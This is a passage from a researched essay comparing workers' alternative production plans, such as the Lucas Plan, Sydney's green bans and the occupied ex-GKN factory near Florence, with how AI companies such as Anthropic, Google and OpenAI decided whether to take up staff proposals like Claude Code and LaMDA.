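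After that the stewards had to deal with the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which jointly represented the industry's unions and insisted on controlling contact between their members and ministers. In April 1978 the stewards' combine committee applied for official recognition, and the Confederation replied that its constitution had no provision for such committees.

Apart from the gap in the rules, union leaders had reason to fear that stewards with their own policies and their own access to ministers would weaken them. Elliott explains that each union organised people across many companies, while the combine organised people from many unions within one company. TASS, a union for technical staff, told its offices that the plan was not its official policy and had failed to win support at a national conference, although its executive raised the subject with the Confederation.

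Ministers used these divisions as a reason to stay out. Benn had moved to another department, and his successor as industry secretary, Eric Varley, left most of the correspondence to his junior ministers. One of them, Gerald Kaufman, told the stewards in November 1976 to go through "the accepted trade union machinery". Both the company and the government were now sending the stewards to unions that would not recognise their committee.

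Another industry minister, Les Huckfield, addressed the substance of the plan in a paper of May 1977. He praised the stewards but argued that moving a large workforce from military to civil products would take about five years, and that a company might need to invest heavily for years before it won a new market. He added that if Lucas took customers from another British manufacturer, it might save its own jobs at the expense of jobs there. He also valued defence exports, then worth about £850 million a year, and thought foreign governments would buy British equipment only if Britain's own forces did.

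These objections are reasonable against converting half the company at once, but weak against trying one or two products. Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham MP, told the Commons in February 1979 that he and others had suggested a feasibility study three and a half years earlier. The government had not arranged one.

The government could have pressed the company to carry out such a plan. According to Huckfield's figures in Hansard, the Ministry of Defence bought a little over a fifth of Lucas Aerospace's production. In June 1978 the government also offered the company about £8 million to help replace the factories it was closing.

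| Government support announced in June 1978 | Value |
|---|---|
| Interest relief grant for Liverpool | £2.2 million |
| Regional development grants for Liverpool | about £890,000 |
| New factory at Huyton, near Liverpool, rent-free for five years | up to £3 million |
| New factory in Bradford, rent-free for two years | up to £2 million |

Ministers expected this money to provide at least 900 jobs, but Huckfield admitted that the company would still employ fewer people overall. When Cryer asked him to confirm that nobody had consulted the combine committee, Huckfield replied that such discussions were normally confidential. Huckfield could have made the aid conditional on a study of the stewards' proposals, but there is no sign in the debate that he tried.

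McLoughlin concludes that the government was unwilling to disturb either military production or its relationship with the unions. Even so, in August 1978 the prime minister, Jim Callaghan, commended the stewards' contribution to industrial relations and advised waiting. Huckfield told the Commons that he had supported a motion to nominate them for the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What came after

In February 1979 ministers finally arranged a meeting with the company and the unions. By then the main subject was a union working party's report on the threatened sites. Labour lost the general election that year, and the Conservatives had little interest in converting arms factories. Committee members recalled that three years of dealing with the Confederation and the Department of Industry had left them too tired to resist the company's next attack on the unions.

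They still had some influence. In 1980 and 1981, according to King, the committee forced the company to accept a one-year halt to new machinery at all its plants while it consulted workers about the effects. This was a real concession, but it concerned how people worked rather than what they made.

Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. That year he received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize for practical answers to social problems, and gave the money to the committee. Tribune's *The Lucas Plan Was a Workers' Alternative to Neoliberalism* (2022) recounts that the Labour-controlled Greater London Council then made him director of technology at its new Greater London Enterprise Board. There he set up workshops where Londoners could use professional equipment to build their own prototypes.

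Committee members had also raised charitable funds for the Centre for Alternative Industrial and Technological Systems, a research centre that opened in 1978 at North East London Polytechnic. They helped found a second unit at Coventry Polytechnic to develop products. Workers at several other companies drew up their own plans. *Socially Useful Production* (2014), a history of the wider movement, concludes that stronger political and economic forces overwhelmed the movement, but notes that its community workshops resemble some that exist today. Lucas Aerospace no longer exists as a separate company.

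### Did the plan save jobs?

The company never adopted the plan, but its supporters say it made redundancies harder to carry out. In *Reply to Dave Albury on Alternative Plans*, George (1980) says that about 5,000 people lost their jobs between 1970 and the development of the plan, but only a little over 1,000 in the next four years, although the company tried to cut 4,000 jobs between 1977 and 1979. George was not a neutral source, because he was involved in some of the campaigns over workers' plans.

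Other estimates of the workforce give some support to the slowdown.

| Date | Workers at Lucas Aerospace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18,000 | Elliott |
| 1974 | about 13,000 | Elliott |
| November 1977 | about 13,000 | Elliott |
| February 1979 | about 11,000 | Tom Litterick MP, in Hansard |
| Autumn 1979 | 11,500 | Albury |

The workforce shrank by about 1,250 a year between 1970 and 1974, then by roughly 300 to 400 a year until 1979. If it was still 13,000 in November 1977, nearly all of the losses after 1974 came within two years, when the plan was already famous, but Elliott may have repeated an old figure.

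The sharpest disagreement is over Merseyside. Albury says that the company threatened 2,000 jobs there in 1978 and that 1,500 went. George says only about 50 had gone since the company announced its proposals in March 1978. Perhaps Albury counted jobs the company had decided to end and George counted people who had left.

Even if George's numbers are right, the plan may not explain them. Rolls-Royce collapsed in the early 1970s, while aerospace sales rose from £71 million to £90 million in 1975–76, and aircraft makers launched several new airliners in 1978. The government paid for the new factories at Huyton and Bradford, and the Confederation claimed that its own representations had helped bring about the Huyton plant.

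The committee could win concessions without proposing new products. In 1975, before the plan's launch, the company threatened to sack 480 people. The committee threatened industrial action, and management agreed to a joint working party. The plan may have strengthened the stewards later by attracting MPs and journalists, whose attention made closures embarrassing. The committee quite likely slowed the job losses, but it is much harder to show that it needed the plan to do so.

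### Was it a distraction?

Albury was writing for revolutionary socialists who wondered whether to copy Lucas, and he advised against it. He argued that workers too weak to win a good pay rise would certainly be too weak to decide what their factory made. In his view, both demands needed the same power to disrupt production, and stewards who spent their time on designs were not building it. He cited an active steward at the engineering company Vickers who had given up union work for evening classes in alternative technology.

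He also thought the plan suited technical staff, who could hope for more satisfying work, while manual and clerical workers had almost no part in it. He worried that managers would use such plans as "glorified suggestion boxes", taking the good ideas without giving up any power.

George replied that Lucas workers had already tried the alternatives that revolutionaries recommended, including wage militancy and occupations, and had still lost jobs. Managers knew how to deal with a strike, but they found it harder to predict what workers would do once they understood the business well enough to challenge its decisions. He pointed to lockouts and industrial action over pay in the summer of 1979 as evidence that the stewards hadn't stopped fighting. He conceded that the committee was weaker than before, and blamed the Confederation for that.

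George's evidence comes too late to settle whether technical staff dominated. He says that 8 of the 14 people who wrote a more recent document on closures were not white-collar workers, but that doesn't show who designed the products in 1975. Albury's fear about suggestion boxes also fits Lucas poorly, because management turned the proposals down when it could have taken the best ones and ignored the committee.

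One small episode supports Albury better. In 1975 the company asked for 45 volunteers for redundancy at its Marston Green plant. The stewards produced a miniature alternative plan, but 37 people took redundancy straight away. Workers who could leave immediately with a payment had little reason to wait for a product that might never be made.

### Were the products ahead of their time?

Salisbury points out that most vehicle makers now build hybrids and that wind turbines make a large contribution to Britain's energy. This foresight is impressive, but it does not show that management made a commercial mistake in 1976. Toyota did not sell the first mass-produced hybrid car until 1997, so a company that started in 1976 might have had to fund two decades of development. People also remember the ideas that came true. Some of the 150 suggestions were bound to come true, while others, such as road-rail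 buses, are still rare.

The economist Grahame Thompson wrote in a 1983 review, which McLoughlin discusses, that a product could work well and help people but still not make enough money to support the workers who built it. He thought the stewards had tried to do too much and should have concentrated on a few products they could sell. He also questioned their assumption that weapons were not socially useful, since many people wanted the country to be able to defend itself.

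Kidney machines and retarders would have been good candidates for a shorter list. Neither was ahead of its time, since Lucas already made kidney machines, patients needed more of them, and nine in ten coaches had no retarder. But sales of both depended heavily on the government, which funded the health service and could have made retarders compulsory. Tierney told the Commons that by February 1979 ministers had praised the plan for more than three years without giving it any practical help.

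## Did other workers' alternative plans fare better?

Some did, mostly when workers wanted to prevent something. In the early 1970s, building workers in Sydney saved parks and old neighbourhoods by refusing to work on the projects that threatened them. Scandinavian printing unions helped design a computer system that a newspaper tried out. Plans by British shipbuilders and Swedish glassmakers failed. Workers near Florence occupied their factory for five years but could not reopen it.

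### Builders who refused to build

During an office-building boom in Sydney, the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers Federation began turning down work because its members objected to what developers wanted to build. These members demolished old buildings, dug foundations and put up scaffolding. The boom had made their labour scarce, so they weren't trying to save their jobs.

In 1971 the developer A. V. Jennings planned to build houses on Kelly's Bush, an area of bushland beside the harbour, and a group of local women asked the union for help. Jennings said it would use non-union labour. Union members on one of its office sites in North Sydney replied that if it did, they would leave that building half finished for good. Jennings gave up the plan, and Kelly's Bush is still open to the public.

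People called these refusals green bans. The branch normally imposed one only if residents asked for it and showed that they had local support. By 1974 it had imposed more than 40. One protected The Rocks, Sydney's oldest district, where a state authority wanted to build towers. The residents drew up a People's Plan to keep the old houses and the people living in them, and the ban gave the residents time to win support for the plan.

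The builders had leverage because developers can't start a tower until workers clear the site. If a developer had borrowed $12 million at 10% interest to buy land, each month without work would cost $100,000 in interest, while the builders could earn their wages elsewhere.

The bans ended when the branch lost control of the workforce. In 1974 the union's national leaders set up a rival branch in New South Wales, and employers helped by insisting that builders join it. The local leaders gave up in March 1975, and the national union expelled them and dropped some of the bans. But several of the sites survived, and the state passed a heritage law in 1977 and a planning law in 1979 that gave residents more say over development. The idea also reached Britain, where Elliott found several unions backing a campaign against demolition in Birmingham.

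### Printers who helped design a computer system

In the early 1980s, Scandinavian newspapers were replacing older typesetting methods with computers, and typographers expected to lose work to journalists, who could now set text themselves. Swedish law required employers to negotiate before making a major change, but they could go ahead if the talks failed.

Unions had already tried to influence how companies introduced computers, and had found that suppliers made most of the important choices before an employer bought a system. So in 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark in a project called UTOPIA, which set out to design better tools for laying out newspaper pages.

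The printers found the researchers' technical diagrams hard to use, so the team made mock-ups from plywood and paper, with projected slides in place of computer screens. Printers acted out the job of laying out a page, and the team changed the design when a step didn't work. The mock-ups were an inexpensive way to find mistakes before anyone wrote the software.

UTOPIA had public research money and a partner that could make the product, the Swedish state-owned company Liber. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet tried out part of Liber's system, but the system never sold widely, and page-layout programs for ordinary personal computers soon offered a cheaper way to do similar work. UTOPIA's method of working with future users was more successful. Designers in many countries adopted it, and they call it participatory design.

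The printers achieved this without a strike. They knew how to make up a page, which was useful to a supplier that wanted to sell to newspapers. They also asked little of newspaper managers, who could try the system and still choose another.

### Shipbuilders and glassmakers

Vickers, a British engineering company, built nuclear submarines at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. When the Labour government planned defence cuts, the company's shop stewards worked with Mary Kaldor of Sussex University on proposals for civilian products. According to Elliott, their 1976 paper recommended wave power, submersibles and tug-barge systems, in which a tug can leave one barge to unload and collect another. They saw no reason why these products should sell worse abroad than weapons.

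The stewards had more official support than their counterparts at Lucas. In May 1976 the executive of the technical union TASS asked its advisory committees to look for alternative products in shipbuilding, aerospace and computing. In June 1977 the Transport and General Workers' Union recommended that the government use its buying power in defence to make companies develop such products. It also wanted ministers to help with contracts, such as those for health service medical equipment.

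The government was in an unusually good position to do this at Barrow. It nationalised the yard in July 1977, which made it both the owner and the main customer. But the yard kept building submarines. Trade unionists in Barrow returned to the idea of civilian marine work in the 1980s, after the yard had returned to private ownership. By then the yard expected to build four large submarines to carry Trident nuclear missiles, the first of which it launched in 1992. With years of naval work ahead, managers had little reason to take a risk on wave power.

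The glassmakers made bottles at Surte in southern Sweden. Elliott says the company wanted to close the factory because it preferred selling non-returnable cans, which were profitable but worse for the environment. With help from technical advisers at a nearby university, the workers argued that closure would harm both the community and the environment. The factory closed in 1978. The workers may well have been right about the environment, but the company did not have to pay for the litter and wasted metal, so it had no financial reason to agree.

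### The occupied factory near Florence

In Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, 422 workers at a factory owned by the engineering group GKN learned by email on 9 July 2021 that they had lost their jobs. The factory made axle parts for the car maker Stellantis. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, found that the British investment company Melrose had bought GKN in 2018 intending to cut costs and sell its factories separately.

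The workers occupied the site within hours. A strike would have been little use because the owner had already stopped production. IrpiMedia describes another GKN plant where more than 500 workers did strike against a proposed closure over 18 months. In Campi Bisenzio, the workers could instead withhold the building and the machines. ZNetwork's *Factory Occupation In Italy* reports that they guarded the factory in eight-hour shifts to stop the owner from moving the equipment abroad. Two months after the email, a court ruled the dismissals unlawful because the company had not properly informed the unions.

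The workers and researchers from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa drew up a plan to make parts for electric buses. RIPESS, a network of social enterprises, describes the plan as a proposed supply chain for green transport. The workers wanted the state to nationalise the factory and let them run it. As Feltrin (2026) explains in *The factory occupation constructing new futures*, Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government would not do so. The factory had meanwhile passed to Francesco Borgomeo, an adviser to Melrose. He promised his own industrial plan, but ZNetwork says it never appeared.

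By early 2023 the workers had a second plan, this time for solar panels and cargo bikes, with about 100 jobs. They formed a cooperative, GKN For Future, and looked for customers before they had anything to sell. Its business plan, published by Insorgiamo (2024), lists preliminary agreements with energy communities and other cooperatives. It also says that Banca Etica, an Italian ethical bank, had agreed to offer cheap loans to buyers of the panels. These agreements are better evidence of demand than the Lucas stewards had for most of their products, though they don't prove that the business would have made money.

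The workers were running out of money, however, and the owner could block their plan by outlasting them. Their spokesman, Dario Salvetti, says in La Voce delle Lotte's *Intervista al Collettivo di Fabbrica ex-GKN* (2026) that they went eight months without pay in 2023, and that wages stopped altogether in January 2024, after they had won a second court case against dismissal. He says people left one by one for other jobs until only the core of the group remained.

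The workers did have some success with the regional government. In December 2024 Tuscany passed a law that they had helped to draft. Unbias the News explains that the law lets local authorities form public consortia to take over a factory site and keep it working, instead of letting the owner sell or dismantle it. The authorities set up a consortium for the area in July 2025.

This consortium's members unanimously adopted a plan in September 2026 that reserves about 40,000 square metres for industry, so Feltrin goes too far in saying that the consortium never began functioning. *Ex GKN, adottato il Piano Regolatore Consortile* (gonews.it, 2026) carries the region's own announcement, in which the regional minister Leonardo Marras says "we owe this plan to the former GKN workers". The workers had won some protection against property speculation, but they had no factory. The plan still needed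 the region's final approval, and the consortium was still looking for companies that might want to use the site.

In July 2026 the former GKN workers decided to start somewhere else. L'Indipendente's *Ex GKN* (2026) reports that about 2,000 supporters had put in €1.15 million, and that the cooperative would rent a building and begin with cargo bikes in September, leaving its solar factory for later. It planned to invest €3.7 million, including €1.8 million in loans, and to employ 24 people in the first year and 47 by the fifth, or 11% of the original 422. Valori's *Ex-Gkn, parte il crowdfunding da 2 milioni per la fabbrica recuperata* describes an earlier campaign for a further €2 million that would have put more than 100 people back to work.

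The occupation ended soon afterwards. A Florence court had just rejected another of the owner's cases against members of the group (Zazoom, *Ex Gkn il Collettivo di fabbrica esulta*, 2026), but the workers were still waiting for their unpaid wages. In August they decided to give up the factory in return for that money (Braun, *Besetzte GKN-Fabrik bei Florenz*, 2026). In October a chain and padlock appeared on the gates (Zazoom, *Gkn finita l’occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato*, 2026).

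The workers who left were not paid immediately. On 27 October lawyers for about 60 workers agreed to settle the workers' dismissal claims for two months' wages each, but only if a court approved the owner's arrangement with its creditors. According to Zazoom's *Ex Gkn svolta giudiziaria Agli operai due mesi di arretrati* (2026), the next hearing was due on 25 November.

### What separates the cases?

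| Case | What workers wanted | What they could withhold | Who helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney green bans, 1971–75 | No building on certain parks and old districts | Labour that developers urgently needed | Residents; the state branch of the union | Stopped several projects, some permanently |
| UTOPIA, 1981–85 | Better computer tools for printers | Knowledge of page layout | Nordic unions; public funders; a state-owned supplier | Trial at a newspaper, few sales |
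| Vickers, from 1976 | Wave power, submersibles and barges | Labour on submarines | A university researcher; two large unions | Yard kept building submarines |
| Surte, 1970s | No closure of the bottle factory | Labour the company no longer wanted | University advisers | Factory closed |
| Ex-GKN, since 2021 | Bus parts, then solar panels and cargo bikes | The factory and its machines | Researchers; climate groups; Tuscany; small investors | Delayed closure and changed regional law; no new production on the site |

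The power to halt work explains much of why some plans fared better than others. The Sydney builders had it and won, while the Surte glassmakers had almost none, because their employer wanted production to stop. The Florence workers occupied the factory instead, which kept their case alive for five years. But an occupation is harder to sustain than a work ban, because a builder who refuses one job can take another, whereas the Florence workers had to guard the factory while living without wages.

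Workers' power to halt work does not explain whose proposals led to a product. The workers represented by the Vickers stewards built submarines that the navy wanted, which should have given them considerable leverage. But there is little sign that they were willing to strike for wave power, and they had little reason to while submarine orders were paying their wages. The printers in the UTOPIA project got further than the Vickers workers without stopping any newspapers.

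UTOPIA's advantage was that other people paid for the work and a supplier had a use for the result. Something similar happened on a small scale at Lucas, where managers at the Burnley factory agreed in January 1977 to build two prototype heat pumps. Elliott says that council houses in Milton Keynes eventually served as the test site, and that some of the Burnley managers thought new products might protect their own jobs too. Without a buyer, the Florence plan had to shrink to what 2,000 small investors and some lenders could support. A funder seems close to essential for making a new product, but can't make customers want it, as Liber discovered.

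Barrow shows that a powerful buyer may not be enough for an alternative plan to succeed. The government owned the yard and had the money to order whatever it liked, but it wanted submarines. Nationalisation might have done equally little for the Florence workers if the government that took over their factory had no use for buses or solar panels.

Official union backing has a weaker connection with success. It was essential in Sydney, where the branch could tell its members not to work on a site. The bans collapsed when employers and the national union broke that control. Union backing also gave UTOPIA access to experienced printers. But at Vickers, two large unions formally supported the general idea and nothing happened. Backing helps if it brings control over labour, money or expertise, which a conference resolution doesn't do by itself.

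Workers generally do better when they ask management to stop something than when they ask it to make something. One group can stop a building by refusing to demolish what stands on the site. To make a heat pump, a company also needs designers, funders, suppliers and customers, and any of them can block it by refusing. If a new product needs five independent approvals, each with a 70% chance, it will get all five only about 17% of the time.

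These cases can't show how much of the difference comes from the request itself. The Sydney builders made an easier request, but they also had scarce skills and worked in a booming market. If they had demanded that developers build cheap housing, they might have got some of that too.

Workers in Florence and at Lucas had more success resisting their employers' decisions than getting their own plans carried out, although the workers, the employer and most of the supporters in each place stayed the same. The Florence workers won court cases against their dismissals and kept the machines in place for years, but neither of their plans put the factory back to work. When Lucas announced about 1,100 redundancies in February 1977, workers banned overtime and refused to move some parts, and Elliott says nobody had lost a job by November. The same workforce had spent over a year trying to get the company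 to negotiate over new products.

Workers who stop something may have to stop it again. Lucas announced new closures early in 1978. The Florence workers won in court, then lost their wages and eventually their contracts. The victories at Kelly's Bush and The Rocks lasted longer because public authorities eventually dropped the plans or protected the land, so workers didn't have to keep refusing to build there.

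### How far the comparison reaches

Five cases are too few to distinguish properly between the four explanations, and most of the people who recorded them were on the workers' side. Elliott advised the Lucas stewards, whose secretary admitted in the pamphlet that they could not be "dispassionate or unbiased" about their plan. Feltrin supports the Florence workers, Insorgiamo is their website, and the announcement on gonews.it comes from a regional government with a reason to advertise progress. The business publication fDi Intelligence notes that the occupation divided public opinion in Italy, which is hard to tell from the more sympathetic accounts.

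The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Historians are more likely to return to a famous success or a dramatic defeat than to a list of products that a manager shelved. Elliott lists proposals from workers at Chrysler, the British Aircraft Corporation and the textile-machine maker Ernest Scragg, but he wrote in 1977 and was mostly describing ideas. Alternative plans probably failed more often than these cases suggest. Work refusals may have too, since a ban that collapsed within a week would have left few records.

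AI researchers are in a very different position from the workers at Surte or Florence because their employers want more of their labour. They resemble the Sydney builders, who had plenty of work and objected to particular projects. A researcher who refuses to help train a model can cause an expensive delay if nobody else can do the job. But Sydney's developers needed workers at a fixed place, and one union branch organised the people who could do the work. An AI company can move a project to another team or country, and a rival can continue similar work even if every researcher at the first company refuses.

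AI researchers who want to make a new product also have an advantage over the workers in these cases. They may be able to build a rough version with a few colleagues and some of the company's computing power, and show it to managers before asking for a budget. The Florence workers needed millions of euros before they could sell their first solar panel.

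## Which staff proposals for products and research do AI companies take up?

AI companies tend to accept ideas that employees can demonstrate with few resources and that seem likely to bring in revenue or produce a more capable model. Even after a good demonstration, a company may reject a product that could damage one of its existing businesses. Some research ideas need so much computing power that nobody can demonstrate them without an executive's consent.

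A typical proposal starts when an employee builds a prototype and colleagues begin to use it. A sponsor, who is an executive or board member, then provides staff and computing power, and finally somebody has to approve a launch. Management can agree at one stage and refuse at the next.

### How Claude Code became a product

Claude Code is a tool that writes, edits and runs software on the user's computer. Its creator, Boris Cherny, joined Anthropic in September 2024 and worked in a small experimental group called Labs. He wanted to learn to use the API, which lets other programs send requests to Claude. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says he built the easiest thing he could in a couple of days. It ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands, so he didn't have to design an interface.

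An early version could tell Cherny what music he was playing. Claude did this by writing a short program to query his music player, which he would not have thought of doing. He posted a demonstration on the company's internal chat and got two reactions.

Colleagues became much more interested after Cherny let the tool write and run code. The people who sat near him tried it first, followed by the wider engineering staff. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the day of its internal release. Cherny recalls in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that the chart of daily users was vertical for days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

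Anthropic started with a team of three and waited for signs of demand before adding more people. One of them was Cat Wu, who had been sending Cherny feedback as a user and became the product manager. The company released the tool to the public in 2025.

Anthropic's staff could use the tool for free, so nobody could tell from the internal numbers how much customers would pay for it. Outside users were soon spending about $6 a day each, or $120 over 20 working days, which was six times the $20 monthly price of the rival coding tool Cursor. Cherny argued that engineers are expensive, so a tool that made one 50% or 70% more productive would be worth the price.

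Cherny also had an easy case to make to management, because Anthropic had already decided that any products it built should involve coding, which would help it improve its models and study safety. Fortune (2026) describes a company roadmap that began with coding and technical customers and then moved to a broader public. Anthropic would probably have released some coding product without Cherny. He influenced what kind of product it was, since he says nobody expected it to run in a terminal, and perhaps how soon it appeared.

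Labs existed to try out unusual ideas, so no executive had to save this one. Another member of the group built MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

### Who gets the chips?

Cherny's prototype ran on a model that Anthropic had already trained. A researcher who wants to change how models learn may have to train a new one, which can take thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Companies also need chips to answer customers' requests, and they can't quickly fix a shortage by buying more, because new chips need data centres and electricity.

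Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research, and 50 teams each want 4,000 of them for a month. The requests total 200,000 chips, so the company can't meet them all even if every idea is good. If a clear result takes 4,000 chips, the company does better to choose 25 teams and refuse the rest than to give every team 2,000 and learn very little. This is a reasonable argument for letting a few executives decide.

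The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who worked on anything other than large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had often received no credits in recent months, or too few to test their ideas properly. Too few credits can be as bad as none, because the team can't produce the evidence it would need to ask for more. The American Bazaar quotes a senior employee who "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

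Jerry Tworek's case shows that even a very strong record may not be enough to win resources for a research proposal. He led the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models and belonged to the core group that made o1 and o3, which The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* calls the foundation of much of the company's recent progress. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that, according to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and he ended up in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He left in January 2026 to explore research he said was "hard to do at OpenAI".

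In response to the wider complaints, OpenAI said that combining research with products people use gives researchers faster feedback and makes their work more rigorous. The company may also have been right to refuse Tworek's idea. Continual learning would be very valuable if it worked, but a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so a convincing test needs a large model and is expensive. The account of the refusal also comes from Tworek's side.

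OpenAI's managers also shelved projects of their own after Google's Gemini 3 beat the company's models on important tests. In an internal "code red" memo, they put off work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT. They did so even though advertising presumably promised more revenue than most researchers' ideas.

### The chatbot Google would not release

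Daniel De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since childhood. Around 2018, while he was an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, he started one called Meena as a side project. Google encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time on work they chose themselves. De Freitas had few staff of his own, so he persuaded colleagues to spend that time on Meena.

His collaborator Noam Shazeer says in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) that De Freitas also went around "panhandling" for colleagues' quotas on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Shazeer first noticed Meena on a scoreboard and wondered why it had 30 credits.

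De Freitas could do this because individual researchers had quotas to lend. Someone who asks 20 colleagues, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing, has an 88% chance of finding at least one supporter. If a single executive controls all the chips and is just as sceptical, the chance is 10%.

Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He joined the project, and the team moved the chatbot onto much larger models and renamed it LaMDA. He told a16z that it became an "internal viral sensation".

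De Freitas and Shazeer then pushed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, and at least once said the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The project still had plenty of support as research. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, and in May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations with it at the company's annual conference. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but wouldn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbots.

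Google had reasons to be careful about releasing a chatbot. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and tools based on LaMDA sometimes made up restaurants. A Google spokesman said that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. Shazeer guessed that large companies worry about launching something that can say anything because they have more to lose than to gain.

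The US Justice Department argued in its antitrust case against Google that the company had held the technology back because it feared for its monopoly in search (Alba and Nylen, 2023). The department pointed to how quickly Google released its own tools once Microsoft began to compete.

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. This suggests that safety standards alone did not decide the timing. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* describes how Google had sped up its AI work after an internal "code red". The timing fits the government's theory, but it also fits a cautious company that accepted more risk once waiting could hurt its business. Either way, De Freitas and Shazeer's arguments were not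 enough to get a chatbot released until a competitor launched one.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later at least partly sided with them. He admits in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little in AI. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that the company was too scared to give people chatbots because chatbots "say dumb things".

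Google's refusal to release LaMDA early turned out to be expensive. NBC Chicago reports that Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion before it had any revenue, and that both founders returned to Google with some of their researchers. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, for OpenAI. This doesn't prove that an early release would have gone well, but Google could have tried a small one, such as access for outside researchers, for far less than $2 billion.

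### A research plan that became Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue a much larger plan. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The announcement was friendly, and Altman said he looked forward to working with them.

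Others left OpenAI over the next few months. The discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* lists Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Benjamin Mann and Amodei's sister Daniela among those leaving.

Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving, with almost no limit, as developers put more computing power into them. Anthropic's founders also had a safety aim. Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that they wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet" on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on (Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*).

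Matuschak also quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split traced it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The founders have talked more about vision and trust. Business Today (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked in June 2026 why anyone would argue with people they didn't trust and whose vision they didn't share. His sister told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders had been running towards something rather than away from something.

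These explanations can all be true. But both sides had reasons to be polite in 2020, and by 2026 they ran rival companies, so the later accounts may be harsher than what people thought at the time. The founders mostly describe a disagreement about direction, and it is hard to identify a particular request that OpenAI turned down, unlike in the departure at Google, where the refusals were specific.

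Anthropic's founders could point to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI language models that several of them had helped build. They could not have run their plan as a side project, because they wanted to train models at the largest scale and choose the priorities themselves. Outside investors backed the plan with $124 million in the first funding round, in May 2021.

Anthropic didn't stay focused on research. Cherny says the company was at first unsure whether it wanted to make products at all, but in January 2026 he told Fortune that "we're an enterprise AI company". Leaving OpenAI gave the founders control over their plan, but they still had to pay for the computing power it needed.

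### Is a cheap demonstration enough?

| Proposal | What a first demonstration took | What approval would have put at risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A few days and an existing model | Very little | Anthropic staffed and launched it |
| LaMDA | Colleagues' spare time and borrowed chips | Google's reputation, perhaps its search business | Google backed the research but refused a release |
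| Continual learning at OpenAI | Probably large training runs | Computing power for the main models | OpenAI reportedly refused, and Tworek left |
| The Anthropic founders' plan | Very large training runs | Management's control of OpenAI's direction | The group left and found investors |

LaMDA is the clearest case in which easily made demonstrations and a promise of revenue were not enough. Its makers had much the same evidence as Cherny, since colleagues loved using it and Shazeer thought the technology could be worth trillions of dollars. The difference was that an engineer can reject bad code from Claude Code, whereas a chatbot's offensive remark could be on the news the next day with Google's name on it.

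Google also had far more to lose than a start-up. Its parent company's revenue was nearly $283 billion in 2022, and most of it came from search advertising. A large company could reasonably refuse a product that a small one would be foolish not to launch, because the large company has more revenue at risk. If a launch had a 5% chance of costing a company a tenth of its yearly revenue, the expected loss would be $1 billion for a company with $200 billion in revenue and $500,000 for one with $100 million.

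GPT-3 shows that a proposal can succeed without being cheap or having customers. OpenAI trained it at great expense before the company had any commercial product. But its backers had already shown with GPT-2 that the approach was promising. They also included Amodei, who, unlike most employees, could approve his own expensive ideas because he set the company's research direction with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

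Perhaps proposals succeed when they help with something executives already want and take little from anything they want more. Demonstrations that need few resources matter because they let an employee get started before asking anyone. But they can't settle a disagreement over priorities, such as the one involving the OpenAI researchers who wanted chips for other work.

Prototypes are also becoming easier to build. Puck reports Cherny's claim that his team used Claude Code to build Claude Cowork, a later Anthropic product, in under two weeks. If anyone can build a prototype that quickly, managers will see many more of them and will need another way to choose. At Anthropic, Wu helps decide which prototypes colleagues should test, according to Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*. An idea she passes over may never get the kind of internal use that counted in Claude Code's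 favor.

### The ideas nobody hears about

Most of the evidence about Claude Code comes from interviews with the people who made it. Cherny says many of the Labs group's ideas were weird and its members had no idea whether those ideas would work, but every idea he names became a product. Brin mentioned Google's "long list of failures" but said there was no need to go through them.

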